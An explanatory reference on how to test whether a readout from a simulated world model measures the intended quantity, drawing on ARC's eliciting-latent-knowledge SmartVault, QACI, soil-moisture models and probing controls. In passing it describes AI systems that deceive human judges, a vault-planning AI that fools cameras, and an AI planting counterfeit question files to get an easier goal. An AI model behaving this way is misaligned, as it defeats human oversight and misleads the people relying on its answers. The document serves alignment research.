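# Testing whether a variable found in a simulated world measures what people meant to ask about

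## What it means to read an answer out of a simulated world

A world model is a simulator, a computer model of some part of the world that someone can run forward to see what would happen under given conditions. *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) likened it to a snow globe that an AI system carries inside itself. Programmers can write a world model by hand, or a neural network can learn one from data, as in the learned weather models now in use.

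Some AI safety researchers would like to read answers to important questions directly from a simulator's internal state, instead of relying on what an AI system says. A readout is a function that takes the internal state and returns an answer. Every readout depends on a choice of which part of the state, or which function of it, represents the thing being asked about. That part or function is the located variable, and what people mean by their question is the intended quantity. The two can differ, so a readout may return sensible answers for a long time while measuring something other than the intended quantity.

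### Why query a model at all

Developers commonly train a question-answering AI by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. Because the judges can see only so much, a false answer that convinces them earns the same reward as a true one. An AI with aims of its own might also have reasons to mislead. A simulator, by contrast, computes the next state from the present one, and whoever wants an answer works it out from those states without having to believe any statement from the simulator.

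In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Ruthenis argued that perfect insight into an AI's world model would be enough to make the AI reliably do what people want, and that this is a more realistic aim than understanding its goals and thoughts as well. The argument depends on the expectation that, as AI systems develop, the world model will form a separate module with consistently formatted parts that stand for concepts people recognise. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposed a plan to build a world model on its own, without an agent on top of it that chooses actions.

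Even then, Ruthenis notes, people have to trust that the process that produces the model won't become dangerous and that the model doesn't contain simulated agents that could do harm. Someone also has to be able to interpret the model. Ruthenis hopes it will be in a symbolic language, and compares interpreting it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Even with a safe, readable model, a person with a question still depends on the simulator being accurate and the readout measuring the right variable.

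### Counting gliders

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a toy universe on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is on (live) or off (dead). Its only rules are that, at every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays on, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours turns on, and all other cells are off. A glider is a particular pattern of five live cells. In empty space it changes shape at each step, and after four steps it is back in its original form, one cell to the right and one cell down.

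A simulator of this universe stores only the grid. If someone asks how many gliders there are, no single cell or fixed group of cells holds the answer, because a glider "drifts across" the grid, as Ruthenis puts it. The readout has to scan the grid. It could compare every three-by-three block with the sixteen forms a glider can take (four shapes in each of four directions), require empty cells around the block, and count the matches. This program is short, and anyone can check it by watching the grid.

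It is short because the person asking already knows which cells make a glider. The task is different for someone who doesn't. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, describes such a case in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022). Scientists watch the grid through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal and report whether their own cell is on. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps. They conclude that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing its shape.

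Next the scientists train a neural network to generate realistic sensor readings. In the example, the network fills a grid at random with a tenth of the cells on, runs Conway's rules for 1,000 steps and returns what the two sensor cells did. So the scientists' model now contains gliders. But "glider" is a term in their theory about sensors, and the model contains only cells, so somebody has to find out which arrangement of cells the word refers to.

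A simpler readout reports a glider whenever B fires 100 steps after A. At the rates in the example, only about one such event in a hundred would be a coincidence, so this readout would be right nearly all the time. But it would also report a glider if anything else set off the sensors at that interval, including a machine somebody built to fool the scientists. A readout like this, which tracks something other than the intended quantity but agrees with it on the cases checked, is called a rival readout.

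### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC, is the source of the example that most later work uses. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. An AI searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good to people, and the vault carries it out.

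Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor, which is the simulator here, has to represent the tampering somewhere to get the footage right, because the tampering determines what the camera records. The simulator's state therefore contains the fact that people want, and they need a readout for the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

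Christiano and colleagues describe two candidates. The direct translator maps the predictor's own account of what happened into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates, checks whether they fall inside the vault, inside a robber's pack or outside the country, and answers from that. The human-imitating readout takes only the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and returns that conclusion. (The report's own name for it is the "human simulator", an awkward term where "simulator" already means the model of the world.)

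An appendix to the report makes the difference exact in the Game of Life. Let *p(h)* be the probability that the predictor gives to a complete history *h* of the grid, once it has thrown out the histories that conflict with the observations. Someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at place *x* at time *t*. The two readouts compute:

- Direct translator: Σ *p(h)* × [1 if the object's cell pattern is at *x* at time *t* in *h*, and 0 if not]
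- Human-imitating readout: Σ *p(h)* × [the probability a person would give to the object being at *x* at time *t*, after seeing what *h* shows to human observers]

Both sums run over all histories and use the same simulator. They differ only in the bracket. The direct translator's bracket depends on the cells themselves, whereas the other bracket depends on them only through what people would observe.

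An earlier blog post, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, describes a case in which the direct translator and the human-imitating readout give different answers. The human observers see only the number of live cells in each block of ten million by ten million. They sort what they see into "still life", which is stable, and "soup", which churns. A soup could contain enough machinery to regulate its own cell count, so that it looks like still life to them. The direct translator would report soup, but the human-imitating readout would report still life, and would keep doing so while the soup broke through a wall that people had built to protect something.

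A scenario is checkable if people can establish the intended quantity without using the readout, and uncheckable otherwise. A clumsy burglary in full view of the camera is checkable, and both readouts get it right. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares their answers. When the diamond is on its pedestal, both return "yes". When the diamond is gone but the footage is unchanged, the direct translator returns "no" and the other readout returns "yes". Training on people's verdicts need not favour the honest readout, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest one.

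Even full access to a perfect simulator would leave open how to recognise a correct match between its parts and everyday things, because nothing in its code is labelled "diamond". Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the simulation's code, enough computing power to run it, and the renderer that turns it into video of ourselves walking around and talking. Ordinary science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules. With the code in hand, people might match its parts to everyday things much sooner, perhaps in a few years, and the true correspondence might "click into place" once someone found it. The researchers find this plausible but are not satisfied with it. They want to be able to describe how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any model they might receive.

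### Where an answer can go wrong

Suppose a readout returns "yes" and the vault turns out to be empty. Either the simulator or the readout could be wrong, and the answer and the empty vault alone don't show which. The simulator may not have predicted the theft, in which case the simulated diamond is still on its pedestal and the readout reported that correctly. Or the simulator may have predicted the theft correctly and the readout misreported the simulation, for instance because the located variable tracks the camera image instead of the diamond.

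An inaccurate simulator and a readout that uses the wrong variable need different repairs. Forecasters improve a simulator by comparing its predictions with what later happens, but this doesn't fix the readout. Accurate predictions don't show that the readout is sound, either. The SmartVault's predictor could forecast every frame of footage perfectly, and the human-imitating readout would still report a stolen diamond as safe.

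A different problem arises when the question has no definite answer in the simulator's terms. ARC's post on gliders describes a glider that hits a piece of debris, begins to fall apart, then hits a second piece and recovers. Even with every cell recorded at every step, it is unclear whether one glider made the whole trip. Christiano and colleagues mention a thief who replaces a diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one at a time, over many years. Knowing more about the physics would not settle whether that counts as a robbery.

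This reference concerns readouts that are wrong about their simulator. It also touches on questions without a definite answer, because they leave a test with no right answer to compare the readout with. It mostly takes the simulator's accuracy as given.

Christiano and colleagues also set borderline questions aside, because they think people could steer a powerful AI safely using only answers to plain questions. In their view, if it has become unclear whether the humans in a predicted future are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. Some answers are definite even near a border, as their example of a chair shows. An AI might model the world as constantly changing fields, without lasting objects. Asked whether this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago, it should still answer "yes", because people explain why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 by saying that it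 is the same chair. If someone has replaced it piece by piece with matching parts in the meantime, people may disagree about the word "same", but it would still be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

### When the simulator has no such variable

The chair is a mild case of ontology mismatch, in which the simulator's variables do not correspond simply, or at all, to the concepts people use. An ontology here is the set of things that a model treats as existing. People think in solid bodies and liquids, while a simulator might hold only atoms. A simulator's concepts can also be higher-level than ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles about ideas and groups, without any variable for what a single person believes. They worry most about a messier mismatch, where the model's parts are neither higher-level nor lower-level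 versions of our concepts and people lack the words to describe them. They point to large language models, whose internals contain some structure that researchers recognise and much that they do not. Ruthenis expects a closer match, arguing that the world itself has a layered structure that any efficient model would pick up. The 2021 report accepts that this may be true but does not rely on it.

A mismatch between the simulator's variables and human concepts makes a readout harder to write and a bad one harder to notice. If a single neuron carried the fact about the diamond, a researcher could look at that neuron and its connections. When the translation is long and intricate, the structure that examiners hope to find may come from the readout itself rather than the simulator. A definition of correct translation would help them check, and the closest Christiano and colleagues come to one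 is a two-stage idea. They suppose that the simulator's variables correspond to reality in some way that makes its predictions good, and that human concepts also correspond to reality in some way. A correct readout would use the first correspondence to go from the simulator's variables to the world, and the second to go from the world to human concepts. They say they cannot specify these correspondences precisely, or even explain why one should expect them to exist.

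Wentworth (2020) reached the same difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* by asking what people care about. He answered that they care about latent variables in their own models of the world. A variable is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather reporter who receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and has to infer whether the sun was shining. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Most of what matters to people is latent. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, and may never find out. The wish is about the friend, so a comforting false report would not fulfil it.

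But the friend in the wish is an element of a human world model, and such elements do not always match anything outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. He states the pointers problem as the question of which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Trees probably have a counterpart, because they are a recurring pattern that helps with prediction, and an alien with a very different model could pick it out. Ghosts probably have none. Miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease, falls in between. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if guests at a party fall ill together from a virus, a readout for believers in miasma should show that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern they use the word for. If someone instead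 poisoned the guests one by one from the guest list, the readout should show that miasma was absent.

Wentworth sees a dilemma for an AI that is supposed to help people. Its predictions may be bad if it adopts the human model, but the things people care about may not be defined in a better one. The 2021 report treats his problem as essentially the same as its own. A readout therefore has to be able to output "no such thing in this simulator", because one that must always return a number will do so even for things the simulator doesn't contain, such as the happiness of ghosts.

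### Finding a file in a simulated universe

Some designs try to avoid concepts like "diamond" and look for something with an exact form. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is a scheme for giving an AI a goal in purely mathematical terms. In outline, a person finds a question in a file on a computer, works on it for a while, and saves an answer in another file. The AI's goal refers to what the answer would have been if the file had held a different question. Leake and Persson define this hypothetical answer in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* by considering all universes that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight, and searching them for the question file.

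In this scheme, a location consists of two programs. One splits a complete state of the universe into the bits of the file and everything else. The other recombines them. Given a different string of the same length, the second program produces a universe in which the computer held that string. The simulation continues from there, and a further search looks for the answer file in its future. Pairs of programs get more weight if they are simple and fast, and if the altered universe shares much of its past with the original.

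The located variable is a file whose exact bits the designers know, so they don't have to settle what counts as a diamond. They still have to locate the file correctly. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a way of splitting off the file in one world will return garbage in the immense majority of other worlds. The hope is that correct pairs of programs work often enough to outweigh the noise.

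The scheme's designers distinguish two kinds of mislocation. A naive mislocation happens by accident, when the programs do not really capture how the computer stores the file and inserting a new question gives a garbled result. An adversarial mislocation is deliberate. The AI itself, wanting an easier goal, or remote aliens wanting to influence the AI, could fill their part of the universe with counterfeit question and answer files that are as easy to find as possible. The counterfeits might then receive most of the weight, and the AI would work towards an answer that the person chosen by its designers never gave.

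Leake and Persson respond with two rules about time. The search takes the states closest in time among those where a pair of programs works, and the question has to come before a second large block of identifying data, which the designers produce before they launch the AI. These rules are meant to exclude counterfeits that the AI makes after its launch. They would not block counterfeits that an outsider had planted earlier in the same way.

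## Checking the readout against cases people can verify

The most direct way to test a readout is to compare its output with the truth in cases people can check. Rival readouts can also do well on this comparison, so a good score means little unless the testers first say exactly what they are measuring and then pick cases where a rival would be wrong. Soil moisture is a useful example because land simulators routinely compute it and people can check it by digging up soil.

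### Write down the quantity first

The answer to "How wet is the soil?" depends on how soil moisture is defined, and Dirmeyer points out in *Soil Moisture Data Sets* that definitions differ. The International Glossary of Hydrology defines it as all the moisture in the ground above the water table. The land-surface models inside weather and climate models represent something closer to the water in the upper soil that can return to the air, directly or through plants. Satellite microwave sensors respond to the top few centimetres of soil, but where vegetation is dense they measure water in and on the plants instead.

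In *On the Nature of Soil Moisture in Land Surface Models*, Koster, Guo and colleagues (2009) compared land-surface models given the same weather data. The models' soil moisture values differed around the world, and differences in soil texture or layer thickness did not fully explain why. The researchers call the quantity "highly model-dependent" and warn against copying one model's values into another. But after they rescaled each model's values by their own mean and variance, the models mostly showed wetter and drier soil at the same times. Koster, Guo and Dirmeyer (2008) had suggested that soil moisture in a reasonably realistic model could serve as an index of the true water content.

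ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, uses such an index to compare models:

Soil Wetness Index = (soil moisture − wilting point) / (field capacity − wilting point)

Plants stop giving off water when soil moisture falls below the wilting point. Field capacity is the most water the model's soil can hold for more than a few hours without rain. The index measures where soil moisture lies between the two, from 0 at the wilting point to 1 at field capacity. Suppose two models both report a soil moisture of 0.25. The first has a wilting point of 0.10 and a field capacity of 0.30, so its index is 0.75 and its soil is fairly wet. The second has a wilting point of 0.20 and a field capacity of 0.45, so its index is 0.20 and its plants are close to wilting.

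The answer to "Is the soil wetter than usual for the time of year?" may carry over from one model to another even if the answer to "How much water does it hold?" does not. Dirmeyer advises against using observations to check the absolute value of a model's soil moisture, and recommends comparing departures from normal. Testers therefore have to fix the depth, area, time and units in advance, and say whether they are asking about a level or a change. The description should be precise enough that the readout could turn out to be wrong, because otherwise testers can explain away any mismatch by saying that the model's variable means something slightly different.

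Clouds raise the same problem. Kay (2012), in *COSP*, wrote that the lack of a consistent definition of clouds had hampered progress in understanding their role in climate change. A climate model stores average cloud properties at each height in a wide column of air. A satellite observes much smaller areas from above, may miss faint clouds, and can't detect low clouds beneath high ones.

Climate scientists deal with this by converting the model's clouds into what a satellite would have recorded and comparing that with the real record. The software package COSP does the conversion with "instrument simulators", which imitate the instrument rather than the climate. Swales, Pincus and Bodas-Salcedo (2018), in *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project Observational Simulator Package*, describe four steps. The software splits each column into small uniform samples, works out each sample's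 optical properties, computes what the satellite would have reported for it, and summarises the results with the same statistics as the real data. But Kay notes that some differences in definition remain. For example, one satellite record includes partly cloudy pixels, and the conversion doesn't capture the effect on thin clouds.

This is a fair way to test a climate model, but it compares only what instruments would record. In the SmartVault, the simulated and real footage could match even if the diamond were gone. The description of the intended quantity therefore has to be about the diamond itself. For instance, it could require that the stone the owner deposited, not a replica, be inside the walls of the vault at noon.

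### List what else the readout might be tracking

Once testers have a description, they can ask what else would produce the same answers most of the time. The table lists some candidates for the soil and for the vault, with a case that would expose each one in the vault.

| What the rival tracks | Water in the top 5 cm of soil | The owner's diamond in the vault | A revealing case in the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
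| A correlate | Humidity of the air | Whether the alarm is silent | A theft that sets off no alarm |
| A cause | Recent rain | Whether a robber got in | A robber gets in but leaves empty-handed |
| An effect | How green the grass is | The weight on the pedestal | A swap for a stone of equal weight |
| A neighbouring definition | Water down to the roots | Whether any diamond is there | A swap for someone else's diamond |
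| A person's conclusion (the human-imitating readout) | What a hydrologist would infer from satellite data | What a viewer would infer from the footage | A theft that leaves the footage unchanged |

A variable that tracks only a cause of the intended quantity can still agree closely with measurements of that quantity. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes LandWM, a simulator that learned about water on land from seven years of satellite measurements over the southern Great Plains of the United States. The designers reserved one variable for the water in the top five centimetres of soil. Physical formulas tie this variable to what the satellites measure, but LandWM never received a soil moisture value in training. The researchers compared the variable with readings from 28 sensors in the ground. The median correlation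 was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect, against 0.79 for an established product based on satellite data. But a simple regression on past rainfall, fitted to each sensor's earlier records, also reached 0.79. Rain is a cause of soil moisture, so a correlation of about 0.8 doesn't by itself show that a variable measures the water in the soil.

High scores can be hard to interpret. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025) reports that a small decoder added to the weather model Aurora predicted soil moisture with a correlation above 0.95, although the original Aurora does not model land-surface processes. Part of that score may come from geography, since deserts are almost always drier than rainforests.

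The human-imitating readout is especially hard to rule out when people supply the labels, for example by judging videos. Predicting those judgements is in one sense the correct way to produce the labels, as Christiano and colleagues observe. Mistakes in the labels also favour this readout, because it repeats them while the direct translator is marked wrong for giving the true answer. Testers therefore need a better source of truth than the evidence that this readout relies on.

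### Pick cases on which the rivals disagree

Past rainfall and soil moisture rise and fall together on most days, so checking more of those days won't distinguish them. LandWM and the regression both used a satellite estimate of rain, and Li and colleagues looked for days when that estimate disagreed with a rain gauge next to the ground sensor. They found 36 storms of at least 10 mm that the satellite estimate had missed. The ground sensors' moisture readings rose by a median of 0.052, while the regression's estimate changed by a median of −0.001 because the rain was missing from its input. LandWM also receives other satellite measurements, which can show that the ground is wet. Its change was closer to the sensor's than the regression's was in 26 to 28 of the 36 storms, depending on the training run.

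This is good evidence that LandWM's variable is not only a record of past rain. It is much weaker evidence that the variable measures soil moisture well in these cases, since LandWM's median change was 0.009, about a sixth of what the sensors recorded. The researchers also examined 54 storms that appeared in the satellite estimate but did not happen. LandWM was closer to the sensor in 31 to 36 of these, which is not much better than chance. On the 462 days when the gauge and the satellite estimate agreed about a storm, LandWM and the regression did about equally well, so a test that used only those days would have shown no difference between them.

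Testers can learn the truth in such cases by withholding some instruments from the simulator and the readout, or by using records that nobody opens until the answers have been recorded. They can also ask about events that haven't happened yet. For example, they might hide a camera in the vault, have an inspector seal a nightly report in an envelope, or go in and look the next morning. Human operators or AI assistants can make more cases checkable.

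Li and colleagues kept all the ground sensors and gauges out of training and model selection. They also fixed every setting before evaluating LandWM once on data from January to September 2025. The median correlation was 0.71 on this test, down from 0.82 in the validation year. The other products also did worse, and only 18 stations reported, so the drop may come more from the new period and the smaller set of stations than from LandWM.

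A withheld instrument can still share a weakness with the simulator's data. According to Dirmeyer, most ground sensors don't measure water directly. They commonly measure the soil's dielectric constant, an electrical property that depends on how much water the soil contains. LandWM's formulas linking soil water to the satellite data also use the soil's dielectric properties. If something other than water changed those properties, the sensor and the simulator might agree and both be wrong. Likewise, a second camera in the vault adds little if a robber can tamper with both cameras through the same network. A more independent check on soil water is to dig up a core of soil and weigh it before and after baking out the water. This is laborious, but testers could do it for a few cases where a shared error would matter most.

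The truth can also leak into the readout's inputs. One of LandWM's satellite data sources comes with quality indicators, such as signal-to-noise ratios, that its producers calculate from the measured signal. Together with the viewing geometry, these indicators explain 96% of the variation in the signal. The designers withheld them from the part of LandWM that predicts the signal, because it could otherwise have predicted each measurement using values calculated from that same measurement. The same problem would arise with a readout for the vault if its input included a log that the inspector had already updated.

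### Hold out whole types of scenario

A common way to test a readout is to split the cases at random, fit it on one part and test it on the other. Many test cases will then have a near-copy among the cases used for fitting, such as the next frame of the same video or the same field a day later. *RigidBench* (2026), which examines how video generators represent physics, avoids this by keeping all the data from a video on one side of the split. The test may still contain only familiar kinds of scenario.

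Testers can make the test harder by leaving a whole kind of case out of the data used to fit the readout. For example, they could sort thefts from the vault by method, such as through the door, through a tunnel or with a guard's help. They would fit the readout without any tunnel thefts, test it on those, and repeat this for each method. The lowest score matters more than the average, because a readout that tracks whether the door has opened, rather than whether a theft has occurred, would do well on most methods and fail on tunnels.

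*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) applies this idea to image models. The benchmark contains scenes drawn in two visual styles, and the researchers fit a readout on one style and test it on the other. If the readout has found where an object is, the style shouldn't matter much. However, in a simpler simulation, they found that a random, untrained network could nearly match a trained one on unfamiliar inputs once it was large enough. They treat passing such a test as a necessary condition for the structure they are looking for, not as proof of it.

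Li and colleagues also trained LandWM on data from a synthetic landscape, where they knew the true soil moisture everywhere. In ten-day forecasts from rain and other weather data, its soil moisture variable had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values. They then repeated the experiment in landscapes that broke LandWM's assumptions. The correlation was 0.78 when the landscape had sideways water flow and irrigation that LandWM had no record of, and 0.81 when the satellite instruments followed different formulas from those in LandWM. These results are reassuring about these two kinds of design error, but they don't cover mistakes that nobody thought to build into the landscape.

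### Controls for a readout fitted to labels

LandWM's designers decided in advance which variable would represent soil moisture. More often, researchers have a network with no such variable and fit a readout to it. They collect internal states, label each one with the right answer, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the state. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.

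In one version of LandWM, Li and colleagues replaced the physical formulas with neural networks. The model forecast the satellite data just as well, but the variable reserved for soil moisture now had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ground sensors. A linear probe fitted to the sensor data reached 0.81 on the same model. They conclude that the model contained the information but that finding it required labels. Fitting a probe is useful if there is no other way to locate a variable. But because a probe is flexible, it can also build its answer from rainfall and other correlates, so a fitted readout needs controls that a variable chosen in advance does not.

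One control is to run the same search on an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues draw on a classical result to show that a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying quantity from an untrained network with enough random features. In their simulation, about a hundred features were enough to recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) reports that a probe identified directions correctly 64.7% of the time from a trained world model and 54.7% from an untrained one. The random baseline was 25%, so about three quarters of the improvement over it required no training of the world model.

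For a readout, this control matters because the state of an untrained network is little more than a scrambled copy of the input. If a probe does as well on the untrained network, it may be computing its answer from the visible evidence, as the human-imitating readout does. A clear advantage for the trained network suggests that the probe uses something the network computes, though that could still be a rival.

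Searches that don't use labels need the same control. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to describe what each feature responds to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from randomised language models often scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. The interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and the score for matching single features to known concepts from 0.72 to 0.69.

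*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for these methods, gives a more encouraging result. On most measures that use labels, autoencoders trained on a real language model clearly outperformed those trained on a randomised one. Comparing a feature with known answers is therefore probably safer than relying on how easily someone can describe it. But the gap that Korznikov and colleagues found was small, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison either.

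Another control is to shuffle the labels before fitting the probe and then test it against the true labels. Its score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the answers are probably leaking into the test or the test is measuring something else. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) applies this control to probes that judge whether an event in a video is physically plausible. The researchers shuffled labels only within matched pairs or within scenes, to keep the benchmark's structure intact, and the scores dropped toward chance. But this control can't reveal that a probe is tracking a rival variable such as recent rain. That probe would also fall to chance, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the rain too.

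Control tasks were an early attempt to measure how much of a score comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network did about as well on the real task, with 97.3%, but it could memorise more of the random labels, scoring 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

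Later researchers criticised this measure and proposed others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially on a randomised language model, so control-task accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the internal states. This penalises complicated probes as well as inaccurate ones. Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the information in a state before and after applying a function to it, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, cites later work that found this almost equivalent to control tasks. A simpler remedy is testing only on words absent from the probe's training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that this makes memorisation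 impossible and control tasks unnecessary in its setting.

Control tasks are still used, but some newer ones test for a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines a language model's internal states at different positions in its chain of reasoning. Each state either succeeds or fails at a task, and a probe might predict the outcome from the position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed all other information from the labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

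The same approach would work for soil moisture. Testers could group days with nearly the same recent rainfall and shuffle the soil moisture labels within each group. A probe that only tracks rain would do about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones, so any advantage with the real labels must come from something other than rain. However, each control tests for only one alternative explanation, and the testers have to think of it first.

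### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a readout passes all the controls and then gets all 300 new cases right. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

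The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are frames from ten videos, and the readout is either right throughout a video or wrong throughout it, then there are only ten independent cases, and the limit on the error rate would be 26%.

It also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine collecting training cases by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. A clean record on 300 such cases would put a limit on the error rate when the weak AI runs the vault, but not for plans found by a stronger AI that searches for footage people like.

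Even when the cases come from the right source, a readout can have a low overall error rate and still miss the events people most want to know about. Suppose there are ten thefts in a thousand nights. A readout that always answers "the diamond is safe" is 99% accurate and detects none of them. A second readout detects eight of the ten thefts and raises twenty false alarms. It is only 97.8% accurate, but most owners would prefer it because its recall, the share of real thefts it detects, is 80% rather than 0%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 8 out of 28, or 29%. Precision can't be calculated for the first readout because it never raises an alarm.

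In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) report this pattern for extreme heat in the Aurora weather model. As they raised the temperature threshold, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 99.0% while recall fell from 95.1% to 79.5%. Their figures imply that only about 3% of cases were above the highest threshold, so always answering "no" would have been about 97% accurate.

Testers also need a separate sample to measure recall. To show that a readout misses fewer than 1% of thefts, they need to test it on about 300 thefts and find no misses. At ten thefts per thousand nights, that would take 30,000 nights. They can stage thefts instead, but then they have to recalculate precision for the real frequency of theft. The readout that detects 80% of thefts would have a precision of about 98% in a test with equal numbers of thefts and quiet nights, compared with 29% in the vault's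 normal use. The staged thefts would also include only methods that the testers know how to carry out.

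## Why agreement on checkable cases need not carry over

A limit on a readout's error rate holds only for new cases from the same source as the tested ones. Uncheckable cases come from a different source almost by definition, because something about them keeps people from learning the truth. Christiano and colleagues argue that collecting more labels isn't enough to close this gap.

### Why correct labels leave a tie

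Suppose people label 10,000 scenarios in the SmartVault, all simple enough for them to be sure whether the diamond is in the room. They then search for a readout whose answers match the labels. The direct translator and the human-imitating readout both match all 10,000, because people reach the right conclusion in every one.

If the search scores a readout only by comparing its answers with the labels, the two readouts get the same score. Changing the scoring formula or adding more scenarios of this kind won't separate them. The readouts disagree only where the footage would fool a person, and people who rely on the footage can't label those scenarios correctly.

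Something other than the labels therefore determines which readout the search returns. If the readout is a neural network, the deciding factor could be some detail of gradient descent, the standard method of training a network through many small adjustments. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which readout gradient descent would find. They want an argument that it wouldn't find the wrong one, though they don't predict that it would.

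Neural networks often answer new questions correctly, even though any set of examples leaves new cases open. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to answer twenty further yes-or-no questions, all consistent with the labels people already have. Most of these are arbitrary, and a training method that favours simple patterns will rarely produce them. But such a method could still produce the human-imitating readout, because that readout describes the process that generated the labels. It could even be simpler than the intended one, if the simulator is much more complicated than a person's picture of the world. A general preference for simple or fast readouts might therefore favour either one.

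A mistake in the labels favours the human-imitating readout only if it follows from how people reason, such as trusting a clear picture, because that readout then repeats the mistake. If a labeller presses the wrong key at random, neither readout matches that label, so they remain tied.

Christiano and colleagues don't see labelling mistakes as the main obstacle. They expect that a training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would still find it if a few were wrong. For example, if the method needed only 10,000 examples, it should tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest several ways to reduce errors:

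- penalising an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better
- training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and leaving out the doubtful cases
- finding the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the result, and checking them again or discarding them.

But even perfect labels would leave the two readouts tied.

### Three ways to label harder cases

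Training would favor the direct translator if people could correctly label some scenarios that would fool a viewer. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get such labels. They treat the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where it fails. One such situation defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely, because the method is meant to work whatever the simulator is like inside. To keep the examples simple, they assume that people and the simulator both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities.

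The builder first proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The direct translator gets this case right, but a readout that imitates the observer does not.

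The breaker answers with a readout that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses and notices number 9. This readout misses a trick only if the simulator misses it too, and then the direct translator also gets it wrong, so the two again perform equally well. Later, the AI that plans for the vault finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The readout reports that the diamond is safe, however thorough the imagined observer is.

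The builder next proposes having AI assistants do research and explain it, so that people learn about the transistors and can label such attacks. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and do this as well as possible. Even so, gradient descent might acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any research that people can follow. Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take much more compute to train.

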